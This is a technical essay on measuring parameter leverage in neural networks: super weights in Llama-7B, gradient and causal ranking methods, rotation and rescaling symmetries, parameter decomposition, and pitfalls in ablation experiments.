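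A super weight may partly resemble weight C. Multiplying Llama-7B's super weight by factors of up to 3 barely changed the model's accuracy, while setting it to zero destroyed the model. Normalisation may explain this, because the later blocks receive almost the same vector until the massive activation becomes much smaller. However, Subramanian and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that curvature is unusually large at a super weight. If a weight's input is M times larger than usual, the second derivative with respect to that weight is M² times larger, other things being equal. Ranking Llama-7B's weights by curvature and checking where its super weight ranks would show which effect is stronger.

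### The search for super weights

Yu and colleagues' search doesn't use derivatives. It relies on the fact that a massive activation at output coordinate j comes mostly from one product, a_k × W_jk. A spike in the down-projection's input therefore reveals k, and a spike in its output reveals j. The search has four steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt. At every layer, record the largest activation entering the down-projection and the largest one leaving it, along with their coordinates.
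2. Find a layer where both values spike.
3. Take the output coordinate j and the input coordinate k. The candidate is W_jk.
4. Set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk greatly.

In Llama-7B, both spikes appear in layer 2, counting from zero. The input spikes at coordinate 7003 and the output at coordinate 3968, so the candidate is weight [3968, 7003].

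The order of the two numbers is easy to get wrong. Yu and colleagues define the matrix so that the row is the output index, 3968, and the column is the input index, 7003, but their figure caption swaps row and column, and Wesel describes the search with the same swap. The mistake would be obvious in Llama-7B, because the matrix has only 4,096 rows and therefore no row 7003. It could go unnoticed in OLMo-1B, where one super weight is at [1764, 1710] and the position [1710, 1764] also exists. An experimenter who zeroed the swapped position would probably see no effect and might conclude that the model has no super weight there.

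The search has to be repeated because several super weights can feed the same output coordinate, so removing the largest contribution can leave others in place. In Llama-30B, Yu and colleagues list two super weights in layer 3 and one in layer 10, all of which feed output coordinate 5633. In OLMo-7B, all four feed coordinate 269. Phi-3-mini has six, with one input coordinate in layer 2 and one in layer 4 each feeding the same three output coordinates.

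The search takes very little compute, but it can only find down-projection weights that produce activation spikes. It would miss down-projection weights that matter without producing a spike, as well as any important parameter elsewhere in the model. It would also work poorly when a massive activation is the sum of many moderate products, because no single weight would be responsible.

Yu and colleagues found that two methods for compressing models already protect super weights without identifying them individually. AWQ, which searches for the best scaling of each channel before rounding the weights, enlarged Llama-7B's super weight by a factor of 12. SqueezeLLM stores the most outlying 0.05% of weights (about 3.5 million in a seven-billion-parameter model) at higher precision, and that set always included the super weights.

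### Why magnitude is a poor guide

A large weight has little effect if its input is usually small. A weight of 1.2 that multiplies an activation of 0.5 adds 0.6 to the output, whereas a weight of 0.8 that multiplies an activation of 500 adds 400.

This probably explains why Subramanian and colleagues did no measurable harm when they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct). In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on ARC-Easy rose slightly, from 74.5% to 74.9%. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, which does have super weights.

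The five models may still have super weights that a search for activation spikes would find. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, is closely related to Llama-3-8B, which collapsed without three of its weights.

### Do the same candidates recur?

A search based on one prompt could find weights that stand out only on that prompt. To check, Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2 and recorded which down-projection weights produced the largest activation spikes on each. They found 58 different positions. Nine appeared in all 1,000 samples, while the next most common appeared in only 63.3%. The set had stopped changing by about the 100th sample.

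The recurring spikes are therefore a stable feature of the model, at least on text from Wikipedia, the source of WikiText-2. But removing a stable spike doesn't necessarily harm the model. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in layer 1, so their list omits at least seven of the nine recurring positions, which are spread over layers 1 to 12. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two weights in this model, so their experiment doesn't show whether each of the nine matters by itself.

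Candidates were less reliable in the mixture-of-experts models that Wesel tested. Wesel adapted Yu and colleagues' code to examine every expert in every layer, and treated a weight as a candidate if the down-projection's input and output both exceeded 50. Some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt, a short sentence about Apple, but disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts.

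Averaging across prompts can hide a rare spike. If an activation reaches 500 on five prompts and stays near zero on the other 95, its average is about 25, below the threshold of 50. Counting the share of prompts with a spike, as Subramanian and colleagues did, would distinguish a rare spike from one that never recurs. A fixed threshold is also hard to compare across models because their activations differ in scale.

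Every mixture-of-experts model in the sample had candidates, but zeroing them made only Qwen3 incoherent. Removing the candidates also didn't eliminate the spikes. Large values remained at the down-projection's input or its output, but no longer at both, so the search found no more candidates. Wesel suspects that these spikes originate outside the down-projection.

Multiple-choice tests can understate the harm from removing super weights, as they did for OLMo-7B. Qwen3 still scored above chance without its super weights on a sample of 570 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, probably because Wesel compared only the scores of the four answer letters.

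### Combining gradients with activations

Newer methods combine gradients and activations, and some predict which words a parameter will promote. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines columns of weight matrices rather than single weights. Each column contains all the weights, up to thousands, that carry one activation to a block's output.

Let w_k be column k and let a_k be the activation that multiplies it. Let J be the Jacobian of the final stream with respect to the block's output, and let U be the matrix that converts the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The response to a unit increase in a_k is

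r_k = U J w_k

This gives one number for each token. A positive number means increasing the activation raises that token's score. Multiplying the response r_k by the activation a_k on a particular prompt gives the column's first-order contribution, a_k r_k. At a single token position, zeroing the column should therefore change the scores by about −a_k r_k. This is the same estimate as −gθ, summed over every weight in the column and calculated for all token scores at once.

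Earlier methods often multiplied w_k by U directly, which leaves out the effect of later layers. DV-Lens includes those layers through J. To reduce computation, Cui and colleagues average J over a set of prompts and use that one estimate for every column in a matrix. The average may be wrong for a particular prompt, especially if the later layers respond differently to different texts.

DV-Lens's predictions were tested by making small changes along 720 columns in nine models and measuring how token scores changed. The predicted direction was right for 98.0% of the scores, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted ranking was much less accurate. Of the tokens predicted to have the 32 largest rises or the 32 largest falls, only 40.7% did. Many of the misses were close, since 61.3% of the predicted tokens were among the 128 largest rises or falls, compared with less than 0.4% by chance.

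The predictions were least accurate in early layers. From the earliest sampled layer to the latest, agreement on direction rose from 94.5% to almost 100%, and the overlap between the lists of 32 rose from 21.4% to 67.2%. We'd expect this, since an early change passes through more layers that can respond to it. It is a drawback for finding super weights, because most known ones are in early layers. The test measured how well DV-Lens predicts sensitivity to small changes, and its predictions could be less accurate for a full ablation.

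Cui and colleagues then edited the weights to test whether the rankings could guide larger changes. For each of ten factual concepts, they calculated the direction in a block's output that most favours the concept's words over the other concepts' words. They reduced the selected columns' component along this direction to suppress an answer, increased it to promote one, or did both to swap one answer for another. They tested 21 models, editing between 0.05% and 5% of the columns.

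The results include only cases where the original model answered correctly. With columns chosen from all the attention and feed-forward matrices together, suppression worked in 61 of 66 cases, promotion in 28 and swapping in 23. Each figure is the best across eight edit sizes, so it may be somewhat optimistic. Suppression is also the least demanding test, since general damage to the model could remove an answer too, so the promotion and swapping results are better evidence that the selected columns influence the chosen fact. But the best results for suppression and swapping required editing 5% of the columns, which in a large model can mean changing hundreds of millions of weights.

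### Causal searches in smaller networks

Smaller networks have few enough units that researchers can intervene on every one. In their experiments on image classifiers, Ahmad and colleagues removed or weakened all of a unit's outgoing weights, and reduced the computation further by working backwards from the output. They first tested the units in the last hidden layer for their effect on one class, and kept those whose removal significantly lowered that class's score. In the layer before, they intervened only on connections leading to the units they had kept, and continued in this way towards the input.

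A search can test units first, by removing each one, and then examine only the connections that lead to units whose removal has a significant effect. This avoids testing many irrelevant connections, but an early mistake affects the rest of the search. If two units can substitute for each other, removing either one alone may have no significant effect, so the search drops both and never examines the connections that lead to them. With thousands of units and a 5% significance threshold, some irrelevant units will also pass by chance.

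CARE, the 2022 repair method from Sun and colleagues, searches for the cause of a specific defect. Let x be a hidden unit's activation and let y measure the defect, such as the probability of the class that a backdoor trigger is meant to produce. The method fixes x at a value β, runs the network on a sample of inputs, and records the average of y:

causal effect of x = average of y when x = β

The time needed to rank the units grows in proportion to their number. In a 139-unit network that predicted people's incomes, the ranking took two minutes, and CARE then adjusted the weights of the top 13.

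Sun and colleagues tested whether the causal ranking helped by repeating the repairs with units ranked by gradient, with units chosen at random, and with every parameter adjustable. The averages in the table are calculated from their results for each network, and some differ from the averages given in their text.

| How they chose what to adjust | Reduction in unfairness | Accuracy lost in fairness repair (points) | Reduction in backdoor success | Reduction in safety violations |
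|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 62% | 1.5 | 99% | 99.8% |
| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 | 27% | 36% |
| At random | 74% | 11.8 | 6% | 24% |
| All parameters | 68% | 20.1 | 36% | 74% |

The causal ranking did much better than the other choices on backdoors and safety violations. On fairness, the other choices removed slightly more of the defect but reduced accuracy far more. Sun and colleagues gave every search the same time limit, so adjusting all the parameters, which required exploring many more values, might have worked better with more time.

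Some of CARE's advantage over gradients in the fairness tests may come from using a better measure. CARE ranked units by their causal effect on unfairness, defined as the difference between the predictions for two people who differ only in a protected characteristic. The gradient ranking used the derivative of the favourable prediction, which can be large for a unit that raises that prediction equally for everyone and so causes no unfairness. Testing a gradient of the unfairness measure would have separated the effect of the measure from that of the causal method.

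### From a shortlist to a confirmed parameter

All the cheap methods can miss important parameters and propose harmless ones, so their rankings work best as shortlists. A practical search of a language model could combine them with direct tests:

1. Choose the output measure and a set of inputs, then propose candidates using rankings with different weaknesses. A forward pass gives the activation spikes, and a backward pass gives −gθ for the chosen behaviour.
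2. Zero each candidate by itself and measure the result. At one second per test, 200 candidates take less than four minutes. Zero other weights of similar size in the same matrix for comparison, and zero the leading candidates in pairs in case one can replace another.
3. Vary the dose by multiplying the weight by several factors between 0 and 1 and a few above 1. For a factor c, the first-order prediction is (c − 1)gθ, so the results also show where the gradient stops being accurate.
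4. Repeat the test on new inputs that played no part in choosing the candidate, including text from a different source.

Testing a weight at several scaling factors between 0 and 1 is worth the extra runs. In the three-weight example, multiplying weight C by any factor between 0.5 and 1 leaves the loss at zero, but a factor of 0.25 raises it to 12.5 and a factor of 0 raises it to 50. Testing only at 0 would reveal the harm but not the factor at which it begins, and testing only at 0.75 would suggest that the weight doesn't matter.

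This procedure can confirm that a parameter has high leverage, but it can't show that a model has no others. Testing a random sample of weights doesn't show this either. Suppose researchers zeroed 1,000 weights chosen at random from seven billion and none of the changes harmed the model. They could be 95% confident that zeroing would be harmful for fewer than about 0.3% of the weights, but that would still allow for about 21 million such weights. If there were only one, the chance of including it in the sample would be about one in seven million.

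## Does leverage depend on how the network is written down?

Two networks with different parameters can compute exactly the same function. Changing a bias by 0.1 may have a large effect in one network and a small effect in the other, and a weight that is essential in one may have no counterpart in the other. Some measurements of leverage therefore depend on how the parameters represent the function as well as on the function itself.

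### Rescaling a unit

Suppose a network computes y = v·ReLU(wx + b). For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Multiplying w and b by 10 and dividing v by 10 therefore leaves y the same for every x. The table applies this to the earlier one-unit example, at x = 2:

| Change to the bias | Effect on y with w = 1, b = −1, v = 10 | Effect on y with w = 10, b = −10, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very small step (the derivative) | 10 per unit | 1 per unit |
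| Raise by 0.2 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Move 20% of the way to zero | +2 | +2 |
| Set to zero | +10 | +10 |

A fixed step has a tenth of the effect in the rescaled network, and at x = 0.9 it has none. Raising the bias by 0.2 there switches the unit on in the first network, but in the second it only moves the pre-activation from −1 to −0.8, which leaves the unit off. Ablation has the same effect in both networks, and the estimates −gθ and ½hθ² are also the same, because the smaller derivatives offset the larger parameter.

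*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each hidden unit can have its own factor. In a ReLU layer, choosing these factors can put the biases with nonzero sensitivity in any order of sensitivity without changing the network's outputs. A sensitivity of zero stays zero. A ranking of hidden biases by raw gradient therefore depends on the chosen factors as well as the function.

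The weights in the SwiGLU blocks of current language models can be rescaled in the same way, because these blocks apply no nonlinear function to the output of W_up. Multiplying row 7003 of W_up by 10 and dividing column 7003 of W_down by 10 would make Llama-7B's super weight ten times smaller and the activation it multiplies ten times larger, but removing the weight would do the same damage. This is another reason not to search for super weights by magnitude.

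The rule holds only approximately for GELU, as *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) points out. The approximation is good for large inputs but poor near zero. Under the rule, GELU(−0.5) would equal GELU(−5)/10, but the first is about −0.15 and the second is almost exactly zero.

### The debate about sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the general form of this argument about sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters. A popular hypothesis was that networks do better on new data when training ends in a flat region.

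Dinh and colleagues multiplied all the weights in one ReLU layer by α and divided the weights in the next layer by α. This divides the first layer's gradient by α and its second derivatives by α². A small enough α makes those second derivatives as large as desired, so for any minimum with nonzero curvature, there is an arbitrarily sharp one that computes the same function. They also showed that more general changes of parameters can make almost any minimum look sharper or flatter than its neighbours.

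In response, later researchers built measures that rescaling can't change. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) proposed one for ReLU networks without biases. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argued that existing measures fail for transformers because attention has many more symmetries than ReLU layers. They redefined sharpness in a way that treats networks related by those symmetries as the same network.

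Another reply, from *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023), is that inconsistencies arise only when someone changes the parameters but keeps measuring steps as before. If a bias is ten times larger in the new network, a step of 0.2 in the old network corresponds to a step of 2 in the new one, and both have the same effect. This is correct, but it doesn't determine which measure of step size to start with, so an experimenter who compares two different biases still has to decide which steps count as equal.

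Invariance alone doesn't make a measure useful. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested adaptive sharpness, the best-known invariant version of sharpness, mostly on transformers. Adaptive sharpness didn't correlate well with performance on new data, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on unfamiliar kinds of data. An invariant measure of leverage could still work, since these tests concern only generalisation, but the results show that it would need testing against real interventions.

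### Rotating the residual stream

Transformers with RMS normalisation have another symmetry, which affects single weights much more. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves the length of every vector, and its transpose, Qᵀ, reverses it. Suppose we replace the residual stream x with Qx throughout the network. RMS normalisation divides by a number that depends only on length, so

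N(Qx) = Q N(x)

For a block that computes W_out φ(W_in N(x) + b_in) + b_out, the new parameters are

W_in → W_in Qᵀ

W_out → Q W_out

b_out → Q b_out

and b_in stays as it was. The matrix Qᵀ undoes the rotation before the nonlinear function, so every hidden unit receives the same pre-activation as before. The block's output is then the old output multiplied by Q, ready to join the rotated stream. The same Q has to apply to the token vectors at the start and, in reverse, to the final output matrix.

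This works only after the learned scales in RMS normalisation are folded into the next weight matrix, because they stretch coordinates by different amounts, which doesn't commute with rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) did this without changing the output. It also converted models such as Phi-2, whose normalisation subtracts the average entry, by moving the subtraction into the preceding output matrix.

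SliceGPT uses the symmetry to shrink models. It first rotates the residual stream so that its variation lies along as few coordinates as possible, which leaves the model's function unchanged. It then deletes the coordinates that vary least, which changes the function slightly. LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks after losing up to a quarter of its parameters.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, did the opposite and spread the stream out evenly. They wanted to store weights and activations in four bits each, which is difficult when a few activations are far larger than the rest. They removed these outliers by rotating the stream with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. After rounding, LLaMA-2 70B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by at most 0.47, even though QuaRot kept no coordinates at higher precision.

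### What happens to a super weight?

Llama-7B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, so every entry of the matching Hadamard rotation is 1/64 or −1/64. If the super weight s were the only nonzero entry in its column of W_down, the rotated column would have 4,096 entries of size s/64. Its length would still be s, because 4,096 × (s/64)² = s².

The rotation spreads out a massive activation in the same way. In the earlier example, one coordinate of the first token's stream was 1,000 and the rest were 1. After the rotation, every coordinate has a magnitude of roughly 16, far below the usual threshold of 100. The rotated model therefore has no massive activation there, although it produces the same text.

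Now suppose an experimenter zeroes one weight in each version, and that the super weight supplied the whole of the 1,000.

- In the original network, the large coordinate falls to zero. The stream's direction turns by about 86 degrees, so the next block receives an almost unrelated vector.
- In the rotated network, one coordinate falls by about 16. The direction turns by less than one degree.

Zeroing any single entry of the rotated column should therefore do little. This conclusion comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and later layers could in principle amplify a one-degree turn. QuaRot's success at four bits supports it indirectly, because rounding changes every weight a little and would be riskier if the model depended on one of them.

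The hidden unit that feeds the column is still easy to find. Its SiLU function acts on one number at a time, so rotating the hidden units before the function and rotating them back afterwards changes the result. For example, two ReLU units with pre-activations 1 and −1 have activations 1 and 0. Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees gives √2 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Rewriting the network can therefore reorder or rescale hidden units, but it can't mix them. QuaRot also rotates the hidden activations, but it does so with an extra operation after the nonlinear function, so the original units still exist just before that operation.

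The claim that one weight is indispensable to Llama-7B is true of the parameters Meta released, but not of every network that computes the same function. After rotation, one hidden unit still writes a large vector in a fixed direction, and the model still depends on that vector.

The rotation likewise leaves scalar biases inside φ unchanged, but it mixes the entries of b_out with one another, so those individual numbers change. A whole bias vector added to the stream keeps its length and effect when it is rotated with the stream, so comparing it with a norm-matched control gives the same result in both versions.

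### Are the trained coordinates special anyway?

Massive activations appear in single coordinates, which is strange if the architecture treats all directions in the residual stream alike. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this pattern to Adam, the standard training algorithm, and rules out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

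Adam's path depends on the coordinates used for the parameters, because Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 1), but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam's first step follows the gradient, so it is proportional to (3, 1) once we undo the rotation. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the same contrast for a whole training run. Rotating the parameters, training and then undoing the rotation gives the same model as training without the rotation if we use plain gradient descent, but a different one if we use Adam.

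*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested OrthoAdam, a training algorithm meant to prevent outlier activations. It rotates each gradient before computing Adam's running estimates, so the estimates no longer line up with the model's coordinates. Models trained this way had almost no outlier activations, as measured by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. This is good evidence that Adam's use of the model's coordinates causes the outliers.

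Low kurtosis is weaker evidence about whether the model depends on a few parts, because kurtosis would also be low if the stream carried a huge constant vector spread evenly over all coordinates, as in the rotated Llama-7B. *S2D* (2026) concludes from this line of research that extreme magnitudes are mostly a by-product of training and not functionally necessary. A finished model can still depend on them, however. Zeroing the hidden units of an OrthoAdam model one at a time would show whether the model still relies on any single unit.

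The coordinates also seem to carry a little meaning apart from the outliers. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of different language models on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original coordinates gave a higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. In a separate comparison of Pythia models, the gap grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, so it arose mostly during training.

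De Varda and colleagues left out the first token, so its massive activations can't explain the result. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original coordinates, so most of the shared structure doesn't lie along single coordinates. The study measured correlations without intervening, so it doesn't show that any coordinate has leverage.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found that the choice of coordinates hardly affects a model's quality. In 25 training runs of a 12-layer model with 13 different fixed rotations built in, the finished models performed equally well. Two ordinary models trained from different random starting points also represented concepts in almost unrelated directions. These results fit the small effect in the correlation study, but they come from one small architecture, and the performance figures exclude failed training runs.

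A search through single weights can succeed because training with Adam tends to concentrate large effects in particular coordinates. This concentration doesn't mean that the function needs those coordinates.

### Choosing a fair step

Comparing the leverage of two parameters requires changing each by a comparable amount. Three definitions of "comparable" work for the rescaled ReLU unit, but each fails in other cases.

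Changing every parameter by **a fraction of its value**, such as 1%, gives the same result before and after rescaling. But 1% of zero is zero, so this measure assigns no leverage to the bias on "yes" from the earlier example, even though raising that bias can control the answer. It would also miss any bias vector that an experimenter has just inserted with a value of zero.

Leverage also depends on where the network's constants are stored. In Phi-2, the carried mean supplies most of a typical gate's effective bias. We could subtract the mean from the gate's input and add its contribution to the gate's own bias. This would leave the function unchanged but make a 1% step in that bias roughly 50 times larger.

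An experimenter can instead set the step as a fraction of the typical activation. For example, the step can move a unit's pre-activation by a tenth of its standard deviation, or a vector added to the stream can be a tenth of the stream's length. This works even when the bias is zero. Rotation doesn't affect it, and neither does multiplying the whole stream by 10, since normalisation removes the factor.

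However, a few tokens can distort the typical length. If one token in a hundred has a stream of length 1,002 and the others have length 64, the root mean square length is about 119. This is nearly twice the usual length, so a step set at a tenth of it is also nearly twice as large. Measuring steps in standard deviations fails for a unit whose pre-activation never varies, because the standard deviation is zero and any step is infinitely large relative to it.

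Attention causes a further problem. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. In a simple attention head, multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every key by 10 leaves all the scores unchanged. But it changes the keys' lengths by different proportions, so a step equal to a tenth of a key's length has a different effect than before.

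**A fixed change in the output.** The third option ignores the parameter's units and asks how far a step moves the model's predictions. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about

½Fδ²

where F is the parameter's Fisher information. This is the average squared derivative of the log probability of a token, with tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Sensitivity per unit of output change is then

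|∂m/∂θ| / √F

In the rescaled ReLU network, the derivative is a tenth as large and F is a hundredth as large, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio also works for a bias of zero. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, F for the bias on "yes" is 0.25, whatever the bias's value. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves a similar invariance for a measure of sharpness based on Fisher information.

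The ratio is undefined in a flat region, where its numerator and denominator are both zero, so it can't be computed for a ReLU unit that is off on every test input. The same problem arises for combinations of parameters. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* notes that Fisher information vanishes along a transformer's symmetry directions, because moving along them doesn't change the output.

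A more basic limitation is that dividing by the output change removes the large overall effect that makes a super weight remarkable, so a parameter scores no higher for ruining every prediction. The ratio is suited to finding a control point, because it is high for a parameter that changes the chosen behaviour and little else. Ablation is a better test of whether a parameter is needed.

These options can make steps comparable, but they don't solve the rotation problem for a single weight, because the rotated column still consists of 4,096 separate parameters, each with a small effect.

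### Looking for directions instead of entries

The super weight is a matrix with one nonzero entry in the original network and one nonzero column in the rotated version. Either matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so both have rank one. A method that searches for influential rank-one pieces could therefore find the same object in either network.

Parameter decomposition is a method of this kind. The version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the AI research company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces:

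W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along v and adds that amount of u to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A remainder term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix.

Many such sums exist, and training picks one in which the model needs few pieces at a time. For each piece and token position, a second neural network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The training procedure multiplies the piece by a number between g and 1, so a piece with g = 1 stays unchanged and a piece with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount, even to zero. With the pieces scaled this way, the model's predictions must stay close to those of the original model. Penalties push the importances towards zero and encourage each piece to matter on few inputs.

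The procedure chooses some of these multipliers at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage. The search makes the test much stricter. When two pieces can replace each other, removing either one does no harm, which can mislead an experimenter who ablates weights one at a time. The search will try removing both. It will also try removing only one of two pieces that cancel, since removing both does no harm.

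*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds on two earlier methods. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition required too much computation to scale well. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition required less and also used rank-one pieces, but chose its multipliers only at random. Methods in this family recovered known mechanisms in toy models, and researchers had applied Stochastic Parameter Decomposition to a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

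The 2026 version decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had interpretable roles. In one attention layer, for example, two pieces worked together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Some attention pieces spanned several heads, so a search through individual heads would have split them up. The pieces gave a better balance between using few parts and reproducing the output than transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a simpler network. The researchers also edited the pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, which is early evidence that a piece can serve as a control point.

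This is promising, but the model is about a hundredth the size of Llama-7B, and the comparisons come from the method's developers. Causal importance shows whether the model depends on a piece at a given token, not how much the output changes per step. The method also penalizes pieces that matter often, which could be a particular problem for constants like Phi-2's carried mean, which the model uses at almost every token. Decomposing a model with a known super weight, before and after a rotation, would test whether the method finds the same piece both times.

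## Could the experiment itself have produced the effect?

An intervention shows that a particular edit changed the output. The experimenter's choices of parameter, edit and measure can each create a large effect or hide one, so whether the result also reveals something about the network depends on those choices.

### The largest of a million effects

Suppose a researcher ablates a million weights, none of which matters, and measures each effect on a small sample of prompts. The measurements then differ only because of noise. If the noise values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest averages about 4.9. A value that high would be very strong evidence that a weight chosen in advance matters, since chance produces one only about once in two million tries. But if the researcher picked the weight because its measured effect was the largest of the million,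 we'd expect a value that high from noise alone. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, the researcher would need a threshold of about 5.3.

Selecting the largest measurement also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true effects vary between weights with a standard deviation of 1, and so does the noise. The largest measurement then averages about 6.9, but half of that is noise, so measuring the same weight again on new prompts would give about 3.4. The second measurement is a fair estimate because the new prompts weren't used to choose the weight. The same correction applies to the choice of a layer or steering strength, since an experimenter who tries 24 layers at ten strengths each and reports the best result has selected it from 240.

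Selection can't explain why Llama-7B collapses without its super weight. Zeroing that one weight raised log perplexity about 77 times as much as zeroing 7,000 other large weights together, and the result held on several datasets.

### Sorting a list of neurons

A sorted list can mislead even when every effect on it is real. Suppose researchers want to know why a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". For each feed-forward neuron, they calculate

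predicted effect = (Eiffel Tower activation − Colosseum activation) × gradient

The gradient is the derivative of the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", measured on the Colosseum prompt. Copying the activations of the top 100 neurons from the first prompt into the second sharply raises the score for "Paris", while copying those of 100 random neurons barely changes it.

Selecting the neurons with the largest effects could make them look like a small, specialised group even in a model without one. Suppose a model has 240,000 neurons whose effects add together and are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The top 100 average about 3.6 standard deviations each, for a total of about 360, while 100 random neurons typically total about 10 in either direction. Selection alone therefore gives the top 100 about 36 times the effect of a random set.

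Two other common controls don't resolve this objection. Reversing the sign of the copied differences should reverse the effect, and copying them to the wrong token should weaken it. Both results would also occur with the top 100 of these random effects, so the controls confirm that the gradient predicted the effects correctly but don't show that the neurons are unusual.

A neuron far outside the range that sorting can explain would be better evidence. In this example, the largest single effect averages about 4.6 standard deviations, so a neuron at 50 standard deviations would stand out. Neurons that stayed at the top for prompts about other landmarks would also be more convincing. Even then, the experiment wouldn't show what editing a neuron's weights would do, because it changes only activations at one token of one prompt.

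### Comparing a network with its untrained twin

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a copy of BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Many components of the model's activations correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than guessing.

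A correction for multiple tests removes the correlations, but the classifier's success is harder to dismiss because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence. An effect can therefore be large compared with chance and still have nothing to do with training. The paper's solution is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights, and check whether the effect is clearly larger in the trained network.

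The value of this comparison depends on the measure. An untrained language model already predicts text about as badly as guessing, so ablating one of its weights can hardly make its perplexity worse. A trained model would therefore show a larger effect than its untrained twin even if the cause were uninteresting. The Phi-2 experiments had a similar problem, since the random copy had no shared inhibition to remove.

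Less drastic controls test narrower explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block, applying a random rotation to a representation, or using a partly trained checkpoint. If an effect survives randomising the block that supposedly causes it, that explanation is wrong.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Experimenters usually ablate an activation in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation copies its value from a different input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) treats resample ablation as another name for activation patching.

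A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a network copies a number x into two activations, a₁ and a₂, and x is 8 on half of all prompts and 12 on the other half. Its output is

output = a₁ + 10 × ReLU(|a₁ − a₂| − 3)

The two activations are equal on every real prompt, so the second term is always zero and the output is x. Here is what happens on a prompt with x = 12:

| Edit | a₁ | a₂ | Output |
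|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Set a₁ to zero | 0 | 12 | 90 |
| Set a₁ to its mean | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Copy a₁ from a prompt with x = 8 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Copy both from that prompt | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Zero ablation has a huge effect, but nearly all of it comes from a term that does nothing on real prompts. Resample ablation uses a value that a₁ often takes, yet it moves the output in the wrong direction because 8 and 12 never occur together. Only copying both activations produces a state that the network could reach by itself. Mean ablation happens to work fairly well here, but it would also activate the extra term if the threshold were 1 instead of 3.

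The choice of replacement value also matters in real models. Owen and colleagues found that setting LLaMA-2-7B's massive activations to zero made its performance collapse, while setting them to their mean did not. Zero ablation alone would have suggested that the model uses whatever information these activations carry about the text.

An experimenter can make a similar comparison for a weight by adding a bias. Zeroing W_jk removes its contribution, W_jk × a_k, from output coordinate j. If the experimenter then adds the average of that contribution back as a constant, only its variation is missing. If the model recovers, the damage came from losing the average. For a super weight, the first token would need its own average, because the gated activation is far larger there than at other tokens.

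### Edits that overwhelm the network

Normalisation makes very large edits especially hard to interpret. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 64 and an experimenter adds a vector of length 640 at right angles to it. Normalisation then shrinks the original stream to about a tenth of its length, so the next block receives nearly the same vector whatever the prompt. The output will probably change on every prompt, but many other vectors of that length would have the same effect, because almost any network fails without its usual input.

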